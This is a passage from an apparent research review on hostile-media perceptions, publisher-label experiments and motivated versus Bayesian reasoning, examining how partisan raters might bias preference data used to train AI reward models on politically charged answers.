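| Favourable | 1.40 | 1.22 | 1.51 | 0.73 |

Both groups rated the critical headlines as critical, but Trump's supporters rated them about one point more so. His opponents likewise saw more slant in the favourable headlines than his supporters did. The two groups' average ratings of the neutral headlines fell on opposite sides of zero, as in the original effect, but both were close to zero. These gaps are much smaller than the one between the Stanford students, who included committed activists and watched half an hour of distressing news. Paid raters are probably more like Jia and Liu's participants than like those students.

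### Machine authors

Readers might assume that an algorithm is objective because no person with opinions is involved. Communication researchers call this shortcut the machine heuristic. If raters use it, they might see less hostile bias in an AI answer than in a newspaper article with the same content.

*Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* reports two experiments with 408 and 789 Americans, run in September and November 2022. Everyone read the same article, attributed to *USA Today*, with three arguments for gun regulation and three against. The byline named a human journalist, an AI system called JAMIE, or both. With the AI byline, people rated the author as less biased against their side, by 0.53 points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second.

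The reduction appeared among people with negative or middling opinions of AI, but not among those who liked it. The researchers had expected the reverse. They suggest that the sceptics were pleasantly surprised that a machine could write such a professional article. If so, the effect may have faded, because few people are still surprised that AI can write a competent news article. The researchers also excluded about a fifth of the participants for failing a check on who had written the article. If the byline affected who failed, the remaining groups were no longer strictly comparable.

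Jia and Liu found no such reduction. The gap between Trump's supporters and opponents was slightly larger with the algorithm byline, but not significantly so. Their participants read short, mostly slanted headlines, while the later experiments used a full, balanced article. Readers may assume a machine is unbiased when the content is balanced, but not when it obviously takes a side.

People who see less bias in a machine also don't necessarily trust it more. *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* reports an experiment in which people thought AI journalists were less biased than human ones but trusted the humans more. Jia and Liu's participants likewise rated human authors as more credible than algorithms. In a third experiment, with 612 people, Franklin Waddell found that news credited to both a human and a machine was the most credible, according to NewsLab.

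These combined bylines may be the closest match to an AI answer that cites CNN or Fox News, since a machine writes the answer using human journalists' material. In the gun-regulation experiments, the combined byline did not reduce hostile perceptions overall. The researchers suggest that readers may have suspected the journalist of using only convenient facts from the AI. Raters of a cited answer might instead suspect the AI of citing only reporting that fits its answer. When a rater compares two AI answers, trust in machines would help both equally.

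### Chatbots with political reputations

Most of the machine-authorship experiments told readers little more than that a machine had written the text, but today's chatbots have political reputations. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants were warned that ChatGPT was politically biased. Even among those who received no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that it was biased against their party. The researchers had worried about this in advance because right-wing media had paid so much attention to "woke AI". The complaint resembles the older one about liberal media, and a rater who believes it may find bias in an answer before reading much of it.

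Some of the perceived bias may be real. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 Americans rate the political slant of answers from 24 models. On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the answers leaned left. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats saw one in those of seven, but Republicans thought the slant was larger.

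This fits the relative form of the effect. Both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-wing slant, so probably many of the answers did lean left and partisanship changed how far left they seemed. One model, for example, said that the death penalty should be abolished, without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. If only Republicans had seen a slant, the answers might have been neutral and the readers biased.

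### What to expect for a balanced AI answer

These studies did not test how opposing partisans rate an AI answer that cites good sources on both sides, so this is a prediction from research on news. If an answer about concealed carry accurately summarises three sources for each side, supporters and opponents of looser laws would probably each tend to think it leans against them. If they were scoring it for fairness, both groups would probably mark it down, and the most committed raters would probably do so most.

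Preference comparisons could reward a slanted answer even when every rater tries to pick the fairer one. Suppose raters place answers on a scale from −5, strongly against looser laws, to +5, strongly in favour, with a fair answer at 0. If each side sees every answer as one point more hostile to it than it is, supporters put the fair answer at −1 and opponents put it at +1. An answer that actually leans one point against looser laws looks neutral to opponents and two points off to supporters. In a pool of 70 opponents and 30 supporters, it would beat the fair answer 70 to 30.

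With equal numbers of raters on each side, the fair and slanted answers tie. Their average scores are also the same, because every rater thinks the fair answer is off by one point, while half think the slanted answer is off by two and half think it isn't off at all. A balanced pool would therefore stop one side from shifting answers toward its views, but its ratings might not reveal a small slant. The one-point error is hypothetical. It puts the two sides two points apart on a neutral answer. The gap was less than one point for Jia and Liu's neutral headlines and almost four points, on a nine-point scale, for the Beirut broadcasts.

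The prediction could easily fail. A chatbot's answer goes to one person, so it is more like a student's essay than a national newspaper, and raters might read it as supporting their own side. Or they might think of the millions of people who will use the finished system, and judge the answer as they would a newspaper article. Most raters are not activists, and in the study by Westwood and colleagues, users rated answers with a neutral stance as less biased than the models' usual answers. So a hostile reaction may lower a fair answer's rating without putting it below a clearly partisan one.

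One side's complaint about a balanced answer can also be right. The research on concealed carry leans against looser laws, so an answer with three sources on each side could make the research look more evenly divided than it is. An opponent of looser laws who called that answer slanted would have a valid complaint, even if he would have made it whatever the research had found.

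## What happens when the publisher's name is changed on identical news

Label-swap experiments change the publisher's name on identical text, whereas Kahan and colleagues changed an author's conclusion and kept his credentials the same. These experiments are the most direct test of whether a rater might prefer an answer just because it cites CNN instead of Fox News. Researchers have run many of them on news readers, with conflicting results. In some, an outlet's name changes partisans' trust by more than a point on a five-point scale, and in others it barely changes their trust.

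### How a label swap works

Researchers randomly assign a publisher's name to the same article and then compare the name's effect across political groups. Suppose Democrats rate an article about concealed carry 3.5 out of 5 under CNN's name and 2.7 under Fox's, while Republicans rate it 2.9 and 3.3. Compared with Fox's name, CNN's raises the rating by 0.8 points among Democrats and lowers it by 0.4 among Republicans. The 1.2-point difference between those effects measures how much the reaction to the name depends on politics. With equal numbers in each party, CNN would be only 0.2 points ahead on average.

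Researchers can randomise the publisher's name but not the reader's party. If Democrats and Republicans react differently to the same name, the cause could be partisanship or something correlated with it, such as age or the channels people grew up watching.

A third version with no publisher's name shows whether the gap comes from distrust of one publisher or trust in the other. If Democrats rate the unnamed article 3.4, CNN's name has added almost nothing and nearly all of the 0.8-point gap comes from distrust of Fox, so a reward model trained on such ratings would learn to penalise Fox. If they rate it 2.8, CNN's name has raised the rating, and the model would learn to favour CNN. The unnamed version also shows whether members of the two parties rate the text differently even when they don't know who published it.

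Some experiments show or hide an article's real publisher instead of swapping it for another. They can measure how seeing an outlet's name changes ratings of its articles, but comparisons between outlets are harder to interpret because the articles differ as well as the names. Researchers have also swapped publisher names on articles given to language models, which may respond differently from human readers.

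### Large effects on trust and perceived bias

For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, one of the earlier studies of this kind, Baum and Gussin (2008) attributed the same report on the 2004 presidential election to CNN, Fox News or a fictional station. According to *Partisan motivated reasoning and misinformation in the media* (Clayton, Davis and colleagues, 2019), people who thought the report came from Fox saw it as more favourable to George W. Bush, relative to John Kerry, than people who thought it came from CNN. Baum and Gussin concluded that readers use an outlet's reputation as a shortcut, which sometimes leads them to see bias in balanced coverage. This supports the idea that perceptions of hostile bias depend partly on people's existing beliefs about the media.

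The largest effects come from a test that showed or hid the names of real publishers. Gallup/Knight Foundation's *An Online Experimental Platform to Assess Trust in the Media* (2018) describes a website that collected new articles daily from seven outlets across the political spectrum. Over four weeks, 3,432 people rated the articles' trustworthiness from 1 to 5. Gallup randomly assigned each person to see the articles with or without the publisher's name, and with or without a picture.

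Without pictures, average trust was 3.22 when the publisher's name was hidden and 3.08 when it was visible. The drop was small because Democrats and Republicans had much larger reactions in opposite directions.

| Outlet (no pictures) | Democrats, name hidden | Democrats, name shown | Republicans, name hidden | Republicans, name shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | 3.86 | 4.30 | 2.86 | 2.16 |
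| Vox | 4.07 | 3.95 | 2.71 | 1.87 |
| Associated Press | 3.93 | 4.22 | 3.02 | 2.58 |
| Fox News | 3.26 | 2.10 | 3.31 | 3.95 |
| Breitbart News | 2.70 | 1.22 | 2.83 | 3.63 |

Democrats and Republicans gave Fox articles almost the same rating when the publisher's name was hidden, but their ratings were 1.85 points apart when it was shown. For articles from *The New York Times*, they differed by a full point even with the name hidden, and showing it roughly doubled that gap. Seeing a disliked outlet's name tended to lower trust more than seeing a liked outlet's name raised it. Among Democrats, Fox's name lowered ratings of its articles by 1.16 points, while the *Times*'s name raised ratings of its articles by 0.44.

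These figures are less reliable than they look. Fewer than one in seven of the 25,000 people Gallup invited took part. Participants chose which articles to rate, so seeing the publisher's name could have affected which ones they opened as well as how they rated them. The full results include an average of 0.86 for one fringe site, which is impossible on a scale that starts at 1, so some of the party figures must be adjusted estimates or errors. When the articles had pictures, Democrats reacted to Fox's name just as strongly, but Republicans' trust in Fox rose by only 0.20 points, compared with 0.64 without pictures, so the Democratic reaction to Fox is the more dependable result.

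In *Reliable Sources?*, Kraft, Davis and colleagues (2021) showed people the same article about immigration under the name of either Fox News or MSNBC, a network with a mostly liberal audience. People rated the article more favourably on qualities such as accuracy, fairness and balance when it seemed to come from the network they preferred. People who normally preferred MSNBC were also less willing to share the Fox version.

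### Choosing between two headlines

A few experiments have used a task similar to a preference comparison. Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, showed 2,011 Americans five pairs of invented Facebook posts. Each post had a headline and one of four sources: Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News or a made-up outlet called "AI News". Half the participants chose the more trustworthy post in each pair, and the other half chose the one they would rather read.

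Posts from an outlet on the participant's own side won 64% of the trust comparisons, and posts from the other side's outlet won 40%. This gap exaggerates the effect of the name because outlets on the participant's side also more often had headlines favoring that side. The researchers wanted realistic posts, so they never gave Fox a pro-Democratic headline or MSNBC a pro-Republican one. After adjusting for the headline and other features, Zoizner and colleagues estimated that the outlet on the participant's side was 15 percentage points above AI News and the opposing outlet was about level with it, so the name itself made a difference of roughly 15 points. Every post had a named source, so the experiment cannot separate trust in one's own side from distrust of the other.

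In the first two experiments in *The Effect of Brand Attribution on Partisan News Consumption* (Longmire-Monford and Howard, 2024), 409 and 358 people chose between real CNN and Fox headlines about the same events. Liberals and conservatives made different choices when they could see the outlets' names, but not when the names were hidden. A third experiment, with 1,600 people, used invented headlines on subjects such as abortion and immigration, and sometimes put the conservative headline under CNN's name and the liberal one under Fox's. Conservatives were more willing to pick a liberal story under Fox's name, and liberals were more willing to pick a conservative story under CNN's.

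Longmire-Monford and Howard also found that the outlet's name affected which headlines people chose because they thought some outlets were more credible than others, though people may also choose a headline because they expect to enjoy the story, not because they think it is better work. In smaller experiments with simulated social media posts, liberals and conservatives both thought misinformation was more accurate when it carried the name of an outlet that matched their politics, again because they found that outlet more credible.

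### Experiments where the name hardly mattered

Clayton and colleagues expected to find a partisan effect but mostly did not find one. In July 2017 they gave 3,932 online workers a three-sentence excerpt about the Republican health care bills then before Congress. The excerpt appeared under a large CNN or Fox News header, or with no source. Its last sentence said either that young adults could stay on their parents' insurance until they turned 26, which was true, or that they would lose it at 18, which was false. Participants then rated the accuracy of the false claim from 1 to 4.

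People who had just read the false claim were much more likely to call it accurate, regardless of their party or the outlet named. Reading the claim had a larger effect than any outlet's name. Fox's header reduced the false version's effect on Democrats by 0.20 points, but Democrats' reaction did not differ significantly from Republicans'. CNN's header did not make Republicans significantly more doubtful. Clayton and colleagues concluded that people tend to believe what they read, even from an outlet on the other side.

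The experiment was large, but its design made names unlikely to matter. The researchers deliberately chose a policy that both parties' voters supported, so nobody had a political reason to reject the text. The accuracy question also nearly repeated a sentence that some participants had just read. The researchers acknowledge that some people may have treated it as an attention check, although they cite other studies suggesting that this is rare.

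Pew Research Center found a similarly limited effect in 2018, when it asked US adults to classify short statements as fact or opinion. One group saw no sources, and another saw each statement randomly attributed to *The New York Times*, Fox News or *USA Today*. With Fox's name attached, Republicans recognised factual statements as factual 77% of the time and Democrats 69%. There was no such gap with the other two names or with no name, and none of the names affected how people classified opinions. The test used only three factual statements, and someone can recognise a statement as factual in form without believing it.

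Social media companies have tried to fight misinformation by making publishers' names easier to see. Dias, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media*, tested this with real headlines, half of them true and half false. In their first experiment, with 562 participants, some people saw no publisher, some saw its web address in small grey type, as on Facebook at the time, and some saw both the address and a large banner with the publisher's logo. Neither the address nor the banner changed how accurate people thought the headlines were or how well they told true from false. A second experiment with 1,845 people compared the grey type with the banner and again found no effect. The banner didn't help either Trump or Clinton supporters tell true from false, but only one of the 24 headlines came from Fox News.

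*Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a 2025 meta-analysis, also found that people were not significantly better or worse at telling true news from false in studies that displayed sources than in studies that didn't. This is weak evidence against partisan name effects, because the studies differed in other ways and because a name can change trust without changing the ability to tell true from false. For example, Fox's name could raise Republicans' trust in true and false stories equally.

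### Why the results differ

The studies probably conflict largely because they asked participants different questions. The publisher's name made more difference when people judged a whole article, an outlet's bias or a story they had not read than when they judged a single claim in front of them. Kraft and colleagues found both patterns in one experiment, where participants' opinion of the article followed the name but they learned about as much from it either way. When participants could not choose which network's version to read, an article attributed to their preferred network increased correct answers to one factual question by 38 percentage points over a control group. The same article attributed to the other network increased them by 32 points, and the six-point difference is not reliable given the study's sample size.

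The scientists in Koehler's study were also more biased in their broad judgments of a study's quality than in their specific ones. An overall preference between two AI answers is a broad judgment, so experiments on general trust are probably a better guide to it than the experiment by Clayton and colleagues.

A publisher's name also matters more when it tells readers something they couldn't guess from the text. Dias, Pennycook and Rand explain their results this way. When one group rated outlets and another rated unlabelled headlines, the trusted outlets tended to have the more plausible headlines. A reader who thinks a headline is absurd therefore learns little from seeing that a disreputable site published it.

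The researchers tested this explanation in a final experiment with 2,007 people. Naming a distrusted publisher lowered belief in plausible headlines and hardly affected implausible ones, which people already doubted. Naming a trusted publisher raised belief in implausible headlines and hardly affected plausible ones. They then checked 120 plausible headlines from hyperpartisan and fake-news sites. They found that 65 were true and 34 contained some falsehood, but could not settle the other 21. Drawing attention to those publishers would therefore have made readers doubt more true headlines than false ones.

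AI answers are usually fluent and plausible, even when they are wrong. If this explanation applies to them, naming a trusted outlet would add little to an answer's rating, while naming a distrusted one could lower it considerably. Democrats' reactions to the *Times* and Fox in the Gallup test fit this pattern. A reward model trained on such ratings could then learn to penalize answers that cite certain outlets, even when those outlets are right.

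When a story is new, readers may also have less information to judge it by. *Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news* tested news in real time and found that source information did help people tell true from false. Dias, Pennycook and Rand used older headlines, and participants may have already heard about some of the stories. AI systems often search the web for recent events, so raters may rely more on publishers' names when judging those answers than when judging answers about well-known facts.

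The text can signal a political side, which changes the effect of the publisher's name. In 2018, the polling company Morning Consult showed 2,200 US adults identical headlines under the logo of CNN, Fox News or an unnamed outlet. When a headline about good job numbers appeared under Fox's logo, 82% of Republicans and 47% of Democrats expected the article to be accurate. Under CNN's logo, the figures were 64% and 63%. The headline suited Republicans because the president was a Republican, and CNN's name offset that advantage. The pattern reversed for a climate change headline. Under CNN's logo, 73% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans expected the article to be accurate, and the gap was smaller under Fox's.

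One explanation is that people give an outlet credit for publishing something its own side won't like, which researchers call "costly talk" because the outlet risks annoying its audience. *What's in a label?* reports an experiment in which people found a story more credible when its political slant didn't match the outlet's. People on both sides might therefore rate an AI answer well if it cited Fox for a finding against looser carry laws. Opponents would like the conclusion, and supporters would find it harder to dismiss as liberal bias.

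The effect also depends on the outlet. A name can only divide readers who recognise it and disagree about it. Fox divides them especially sharply, and it was the only name that split the parties in Pew Research Center's test. In the Gallup test, the names of two lesser-known partisan sites, Media Matters and 100PercentFedUp, made no significant difference to average trust. Democrats and Republicans still reacted to them in opposite directions in some comparisons, perhaps because the sites' names or headlines revealed their politics. Many of the pages an AI system cites come from institutes, trade sites and local papers that raters won't recognise, so the results for CNN and Fox are probably near the upper end of the effect a name can have.

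### Names compared with content

An answer's content should affect its rating more than its publisher's name does. Whether content had the larger effect in these experiments depends on what "content" means, which can be whether a claim is true, whether it suits the reader's politics, or, in the health care experiment, just whether the reader had seen the claim.

In a British experiment, the BBC's name raised a message's credibility at least as much as being true did. Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues (2025), in *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 2,580 WhatsApp users a true or false message about climate change or voter identification. Some messages carried a BBC News logo and link, and others had no source. The true climate message said that the sun's natural cycle would lower temperatures this century by 0.1 to 0.2°C, and the false one said 2°C. On a scale from 0 to 4, average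 credibility was 1.95 with the BBC's name and 1.75 without it, compared with 1.93 for true messages and 1.77 for false ones.

| Message | Average credibility (0–4) |
|---|---|
| True, BBC | 2.01 |
| False, BBC | 1.89 |
| True, no source | 1.84 |
| False, no source | 1.65 |

People found a false message with the BBC's name about as credible as a true one without it. The BBC's name and the truth of the message each had a small effect, and the true and false versions were hard to tell apart without specialist knowledge. Raters often lack such knowledge too when they judge AI answers about research.

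Results are more mixed when the effect of the publisher's name is compared with that of the content's political slant. In Morning Consult's jobs example, changing the logo from CNN to Fox raised the share of Republicans who expected accuracy by 18 points and lowered the share of Democrats who did by 16. Averaged over the two logos, Republicans were 18 points more likely than Democrats to expect accuracy, which is a rough measure of how much more the headline itself appealed to them. The name and the content therefore mattered about equally, but this headline was one of the most divisive in the survey, so it is not typical.

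*Trust in Survey Results*, however, describes a 2017 experiment in which the network reporting a poll had no significant effect on how credible people found it. The researchers varied whether the poll showed support for or opposition to gun control or abortion, and whether Fox News or MSNBC reported it. People's existing opinions had the strongest influence on their judgments. Someone with a firm view on guns may need only the result to decide whether to believe the poll. If raters behave the same way, the conclusion of an answer about concealed carry will matter more to them than whether it cites CNN or Fox.

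In the Gallup test, the share of partisan disagreement that came from the publisher's name depended on the outlet. Democrats and Republicans differed by 1.36 points on Vox articles when the name was hidden, and showing it added another 0.72. For Fox, almost all of the disagreement came from the name. Vox's subjects and writing style may have been enough to divide readers, whereas the Fox articles in the sample seem to have been fairly ordinary news.

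The publisher's name therefore matters most when the content gives readers little reason to prefer one version, as when two AI answers reach the same conclusion but cite different outlets. It matters less when readers can see that they disagree with the conclusion, as when one answer says looser gun-carry laws reduce crime and the other says they don't.

### Evidence from outside the United States

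Most label-swap experiments use American outlets, and it is unclear how far their results apply in countries with less partisan media. In the British experiment, the BBC's name had about the same effect on people of different political views. But the BBC has an audience across the political spectrum, and a newspaper with a strong political identity might have divided British readers, so this result doesn't show that they are less partisan than Americans.

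Vaccari and colleagues also describe an experiment in Hong Kong that used a story about Chinese police's role in suppressing protests against an extradition bill. Attributing the story to a pro-opposition news outlet did not change how false the sample as a whole thought it was, but it did change the judgments of people who supported extradition. This resembles the American results, where the publisher's name affected one political group but barely changed the average. In Colombia and Mexico, another team found that a link to the outlet that had published a false story made the story more credible, even though such links are meant to help readers check claims.

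Developers who recruit raters in several countries would need to know which outlets divide people in each. A rater in Manila may have no strong feelings about Fox News, and so would be less partisan about American sources but also less able to judge them.

### From news readers to paid raters

Some participants in these experiments resemble paid raters more closely than ordinary news readers do. Clayton and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and paid them $0.70 for about four minutes. Their sample had 2,107 Democrats and 1,079 Republicans. A developer who recruited raters from the same site without checking their politics could end up with a similar imbalance.

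Participants in these experiments usually read a headline or a few sentences under one prominent name, while someone rating an AI answer may read several hundred words with six small links to different publishers. The links look more like the small grey web addresses on Facebook than like a large network logo, which is a reason to expect weaker effects. Raters might also pay less attention to each name when there are several, or they might notice only the one they dislike. Experiments that put one name on one text cannot show whether an answer that cites both CNN and Fox would reassure both sides or irritate both.

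Paid raters also make the same kind of judgment hundreds of times. With practice, they may learn to ignore names, or they may come to rely on them to save time. The news experiments mostly lasted a few minutes, and their participants had no supervisor checking their work.

Zoizner and colleagues' estimate suggests that about 65% of partisans would choose a headline from their own side's outlet over an otherwise equal one from the other side's. If raters of AI answers reacted as news readers do, an answer citing a Democratic-leaning outlet would beat an equally good answer citing Fox by about 56 votes to 44 in a pool of 70 Democrats and 30 Republicans. This is a slightly smaller margin than the 58 to 42 in the earlier invented example.

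The estimate applies only when the answers are otherwise equal. If one answer is obviously wrong or badly written, most raters will reject it whatever it cites. But the frequent disagreements between experts and voters in *Search Arena* suggest that many comparisons are close, and a small preference can then decide the vote. A reward model trained on many thousands of such votes could learn a preference for certain outlets that would be hard to see in any one rater's choices.

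## Whether trusting agreeable sources is bias or reasonable inference

It can be reasonable for people to trust a publisher more when it agrees with them. The surer someone is of a fact, the more reason they have to doubt a source that denies it. Ordinary rules of probability therefore predict much of what the experiments on partisan trust found, which is a serious objection to treating those findings as evidence of bias.

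### Distrust without a motive

Suppose a reader comes across an unfamiliar institute that says looser carry laws increase violent crime. The institute must either assert the claim or deny it. On such questions, a reliable source is right 90% of the time and an unreliable one 50% of the time. The reader doesn't know which kind the institute is, so gives each an even chance.

Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true and a source is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. A reliable source would assert the claim 90% of the time if it is true and, by mistake, 10% of the time if it is false, so the reader's probability that a reliable source would assert it is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. An unreliable source would assert it half the time either way. If the source asserts the claim, then by Bayes' rule the probability that the source is reliable rises from 50% to 0.74 / (0.74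 + 0.50), or about 60%.

A second reader thinks the claim is 20% likely to be true. For this reader, the chance that a reliable source would assert it is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, so the chance that the institute is reliable falls to 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.50), or about 34%.

| Belief in the claim beforehand | Chance a reliable source would assert it | Chance an unreliable source would assert it | Trust in the source afterwards | Belief in the claim afterwards |
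|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 50% | 60% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 20% | 26% | 50% | 34% | 37% |

The two readers' ratings of the same institute end up about 25 points apart, although neither reader cares what the answer is. If the institute had denied the claim, their ratings would have been reversed.

Both readers still move toward the claim, including the one who now trusts the institute less. Guess and Coppock's participants did much the same with research on the death penalty. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand describe an older example in *Bayesian or biased?* (2020). In 1987 the psychologist Ziva Kunda showed people research linking heavy coffee drinking in women to a disease. Women who drank a lot of coffee criticised the research more than others, but they also came to think they were much more likely to get the disease. A harsh rating is therefore weak evidence that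 the rater has refused to learn.

Readers can easily get this wrong even without a motive. The sceptical reader might first lower their estimate of the institute's reliability to 34% and then use that figure to decide how much to believe the claim. This counts the same doubt twice and gives 30% instead of the correct 37%. A developer could make a similar mistake by asking raters to score an answer's sources and conclusion separately and then adding the scores.

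Small differences also grow as a source makes more claims. Suppose the institute makes five unrelated claims, and the first reader gives each an 80% chance of being true while the second gives each 20%. If neither can check any of them, the first reader will be about 88% sure that the institute is reliable and the second about 4% sure. Two people who reason perfectly could therefore hold nearly opposite opinions of an outlet after reading a handful of its articles. Democrats and Republicans differ roughly this much about CNN and Fox News.

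### Why the usual experiments are ambiguous

*Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020), by the same three researchers, argues that the two most common experimental designs cannot separate this kind of inference from a wish to be right. One design describes the same methods to everyone but varies whether the conclusion is congenial. The other presents the same information but varies whether the source is congenial. Both designs are confounded because changing the conclusion or the source changes more than people's motivation.

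The first design includes Kahan and colleagues' invented experts and the classic death penalty experiments. In those experiments, the conclusions participants welcomed also fitted what they already believed. The second design includes the label swaps. A Democrat who rates an article lower under Fox's name might be defending a political side, or might honestly believe that Fox makes more mistakes.

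Druckman and McGrath argue similarly about climate change in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (2019). They say the evidence for motivated reasoning is equally consistent with people wanting accurate beliefs but disagreeing about which evidence is credible. Motives could still play a role, so researchers need a design in which the two explanations predict different results.

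### Thaler's experiment

A reader who gives a claim exactly a 50% chance, as in the middle row of the table, learns nothing about the source from hearing it assert the claim. Thaler (2024) built an experiment on this fact and reports in *The Fake News Effect* that people still trusted political messages more when the messages suited their party.

Participants first answered a factual question with a number. In one question, they were told that the US rate of murder and manslaughter was 54 per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and had to guess the rate in 2016. Their answer had to be a figure they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low, which is the median of their beliefs. They then read a message that the true answer was greater or less than their guess. The message came at random from either True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which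 was always wrong. Participants did not know which source had sent it, and rated the chance that it was True News from 0/10 to 10/10.

Suppose a Republican guesses 55 and reads that the answer is greater. True News would send this message only if the rate was above 55, and Fake News only if it was below 55. He has just said that each has a 50% chance, so the message is equally likely from either source and should not change his belief about which one sent it. The same is true of a Democrat who guessed 45, and of anyone else, because the experiment fitted each message to the person's own guess.

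Thaler expresses this as a sum, using log-odds, a scale on which independent pieces of evidence add up:

log-odds that the source is true = log-odds beforehand + log(likelihood ratio) + φ × motive

The likelihood ratio is the chance of getting the message from True News divided by the chance of getting it from Fake News. Here both chances are 0.5, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero. The motive term is larger when the person would like to believe the message, and φ (phi) is the person's susceptibility to motivated reasoning, which is zero for a pure Bayesian. The design also rules out some nonpolitical errors, such as a general tendency to overreact or underreact to evidence, because multiplying a logarithm of zero by the wrong number still gives zero.

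Thaler ran the experiment in June 2018 on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Of the 1,300 people who finished, 987 passed the attention and comprehension checks. The main analysis excluded the 90 who rated the two parties equally, leaving 627 who preferred the Democrats and 270 who preferred the Republicans. Participants answered questions on nine political topics, including crime, refugees, racial discrimination, climate change and gun laws. For each topic, Thaler assigned each party's supporters a preferred direction for the answer. On murder rates, for example, Republicans would prefer a higher figure for Obama's last year.

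On average, participants thought a message favouring their party was 9.1 percentage points more likely to be True News than one that went against it (standard error 0.6 points). The effect was statistically significant on eight of the nine topics individually, and was larger among stronger partisans. Compared with messages on three neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, participants trusted favourable messages about four points more and unfavourable ones about five points less.

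Participants also trusted Fake News more than True News, by six points, on the political topics but not on the neutral ones. This follows from the experiment's design. When someone's guess is too high, True News tells them the answer is lower and Fake News tells them it is higher. If party loyalty helped push the guess too high, they will welcome the false message more than the true one.

Half the participants could revise their guesses after reading the message. They followed favourable messages more often than unfavourable ones, but the difference almost disappeared once Thaler accounted for how much they trusted each message. They were also more likely to follow a message that took them further from the average guess than one that brought them closer to it. In a rival account, economists including Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro have modelled how Bayesian readers with different priors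 could come to trust different outlets, but according to Thaler, these models do not predict that people will change their minds after an uninformative message.

The nine-point gap is smaller than the gap of about 25 points that each reader in the table would show between a claim that fits their beliefs and one that doesn't. These figures are invented, so they can't prove that prior beliefs matter more than motives in real life. But they show that a 25-point gap between partisans in a label-swap experiment could arise without any influence from motive.

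### Objections to the experiment

People who don't understand what a median is may have given some other figure, such as an average, in which case a message might carry information about its source. Thaler found similar effects among answers exactly halfway between a person's own upper and lower bounds, where the average and the median are likely to be close. It also doesn't matter if people thought that Fake News sent random messages instead of false ones, because each message would still be equally likely from either source.

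A person who took "Fake News" to mean news biased against their party could reasonably trust favourable messages more. But they should then also change their beliefs more after a favourable message than after an unfavourable one they trusted equally, and participants did not clearly do this. Thaler concedes that the data are too imprecise to rule out that some participants read the term this way.

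Participants might also have answered to support their party instead of reporting their beliefs, although their chance of a $10 bonus depended on accuracy. But this wouldn't explain why their second guesses moved further toward their party, since people who had already slanted their first guess to make a point would have had no reason to slant the second one further.

Another explanation is that people may guess quickly, then think again when the next page appears and recall more facts that favour their party. Their first answer would then not be their real median. Thaler replies that people spent about the same time on favourable and unfavourable messages (14.6 and 14.8 seconds), but this only partly answers the objection, because a second look could bring the same facts to mind after either message.

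Thaler publicly registered the main experiment in May 2020, almost two years after it finished, so the registration could not have prevented him from choosing his analysis after seeing the data. The replication therefore deserves more weight. Thaler registered it in advance, ran it a year after the original with new participants and more political questions, and confirmed the main results.

In a companion paper, *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020), Thaler separated political motives from a general wish for good news by using topics where the two sometimes conflicted and others that were nonpolitical. On the nonpolitical topics, optimism about the world made almost no difference to people's judgments. People seem to favour what supports their side more than what would be pleasant if true.

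### Tests with more realistic information

In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (2025), Little and Nunnari object that ordinary news does not come as a message saying whether the truth lies above or below the reader's guess. They offer a test that uses real political arguments. The order in which information arrives should not affect a Bayesian's final belief, but it might affect the belief of someone who wants to reach a particular conclusion. For example, a Republican who already knows that Republicans back a proposal may pay less attention to an argument against it than one who learns of that support after the argument.

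In their first study, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans read about six real state ballot proposals. Each proposal had supporters in both parties, so the researchers could show Democratic supporters and Republican opponents, or the reverse, without deceiving participants. An endorsement from a participant's own party raised support by about 12 points compared with one from the other party. Participants also rated an argument about 10 points higher out of 100 when it fitted their earlier opinion of the proposal. In many experiments, either result would have counted as evidence of motivated reasoning, but here the endorsement had no more effect when people saw it before the argument than after it.

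The second study removed the party labels and assigned another 1,500 people to write an argument for or against a proposal. The two sides ended up about 7 points apart when people learned their side only after reading the information, and nearly 12 points apart when they learned it beforehand. Little and Nunnari conclude that arguing produces motivated reasoning more readily than partisanship does. A rater who only compares two answers is closer to the first study, while one who must write a defence of a choice may be closer to the second.

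The null result may not extend to issues like guns or immigration, which probably arouse more loyalty than proposals with support in both parties, such as a change to the voting system in Colorado. The test also cannot detect motives that shaped people's beliefs before the study, as Little and Nunnari acknowledge.

Two other projects measured prior beliefs and tried to separate their effects statistically from those of political preferences. *Of preferences and priors* reports four studies with 4,010 participants. Some participants judged the quality of a piece of politically relevant research before knowing its results, and others judged it afterwards. The first group's ratings served as a benchmark, since people could not favour a result they had not seen. Among those who knew the results, political preferences and prior beliefs independently biased the ratings.

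In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) gave 2,355 Americans from a nationally representative panel a small table of results and asked whether a policy had increased or decreased some outcome, such as gun deaths. The right answer depended only on the numbers. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to get it right when it suited their politics. After the researchers accounted for people's prior beliefs about the policy's effects, the advantage was still 8.1 points. Agreement with those beliefs separately added about 6 points.

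Politics therefore seems to distort judgment more than different beliefs would explain, at least on heated topics, but it doesn't always do so. When *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* tested 1,114 people on similar tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns, Democrats and Republicans did about equally well whichever conclusion the data supported.

### Whether better reasoners are less biased

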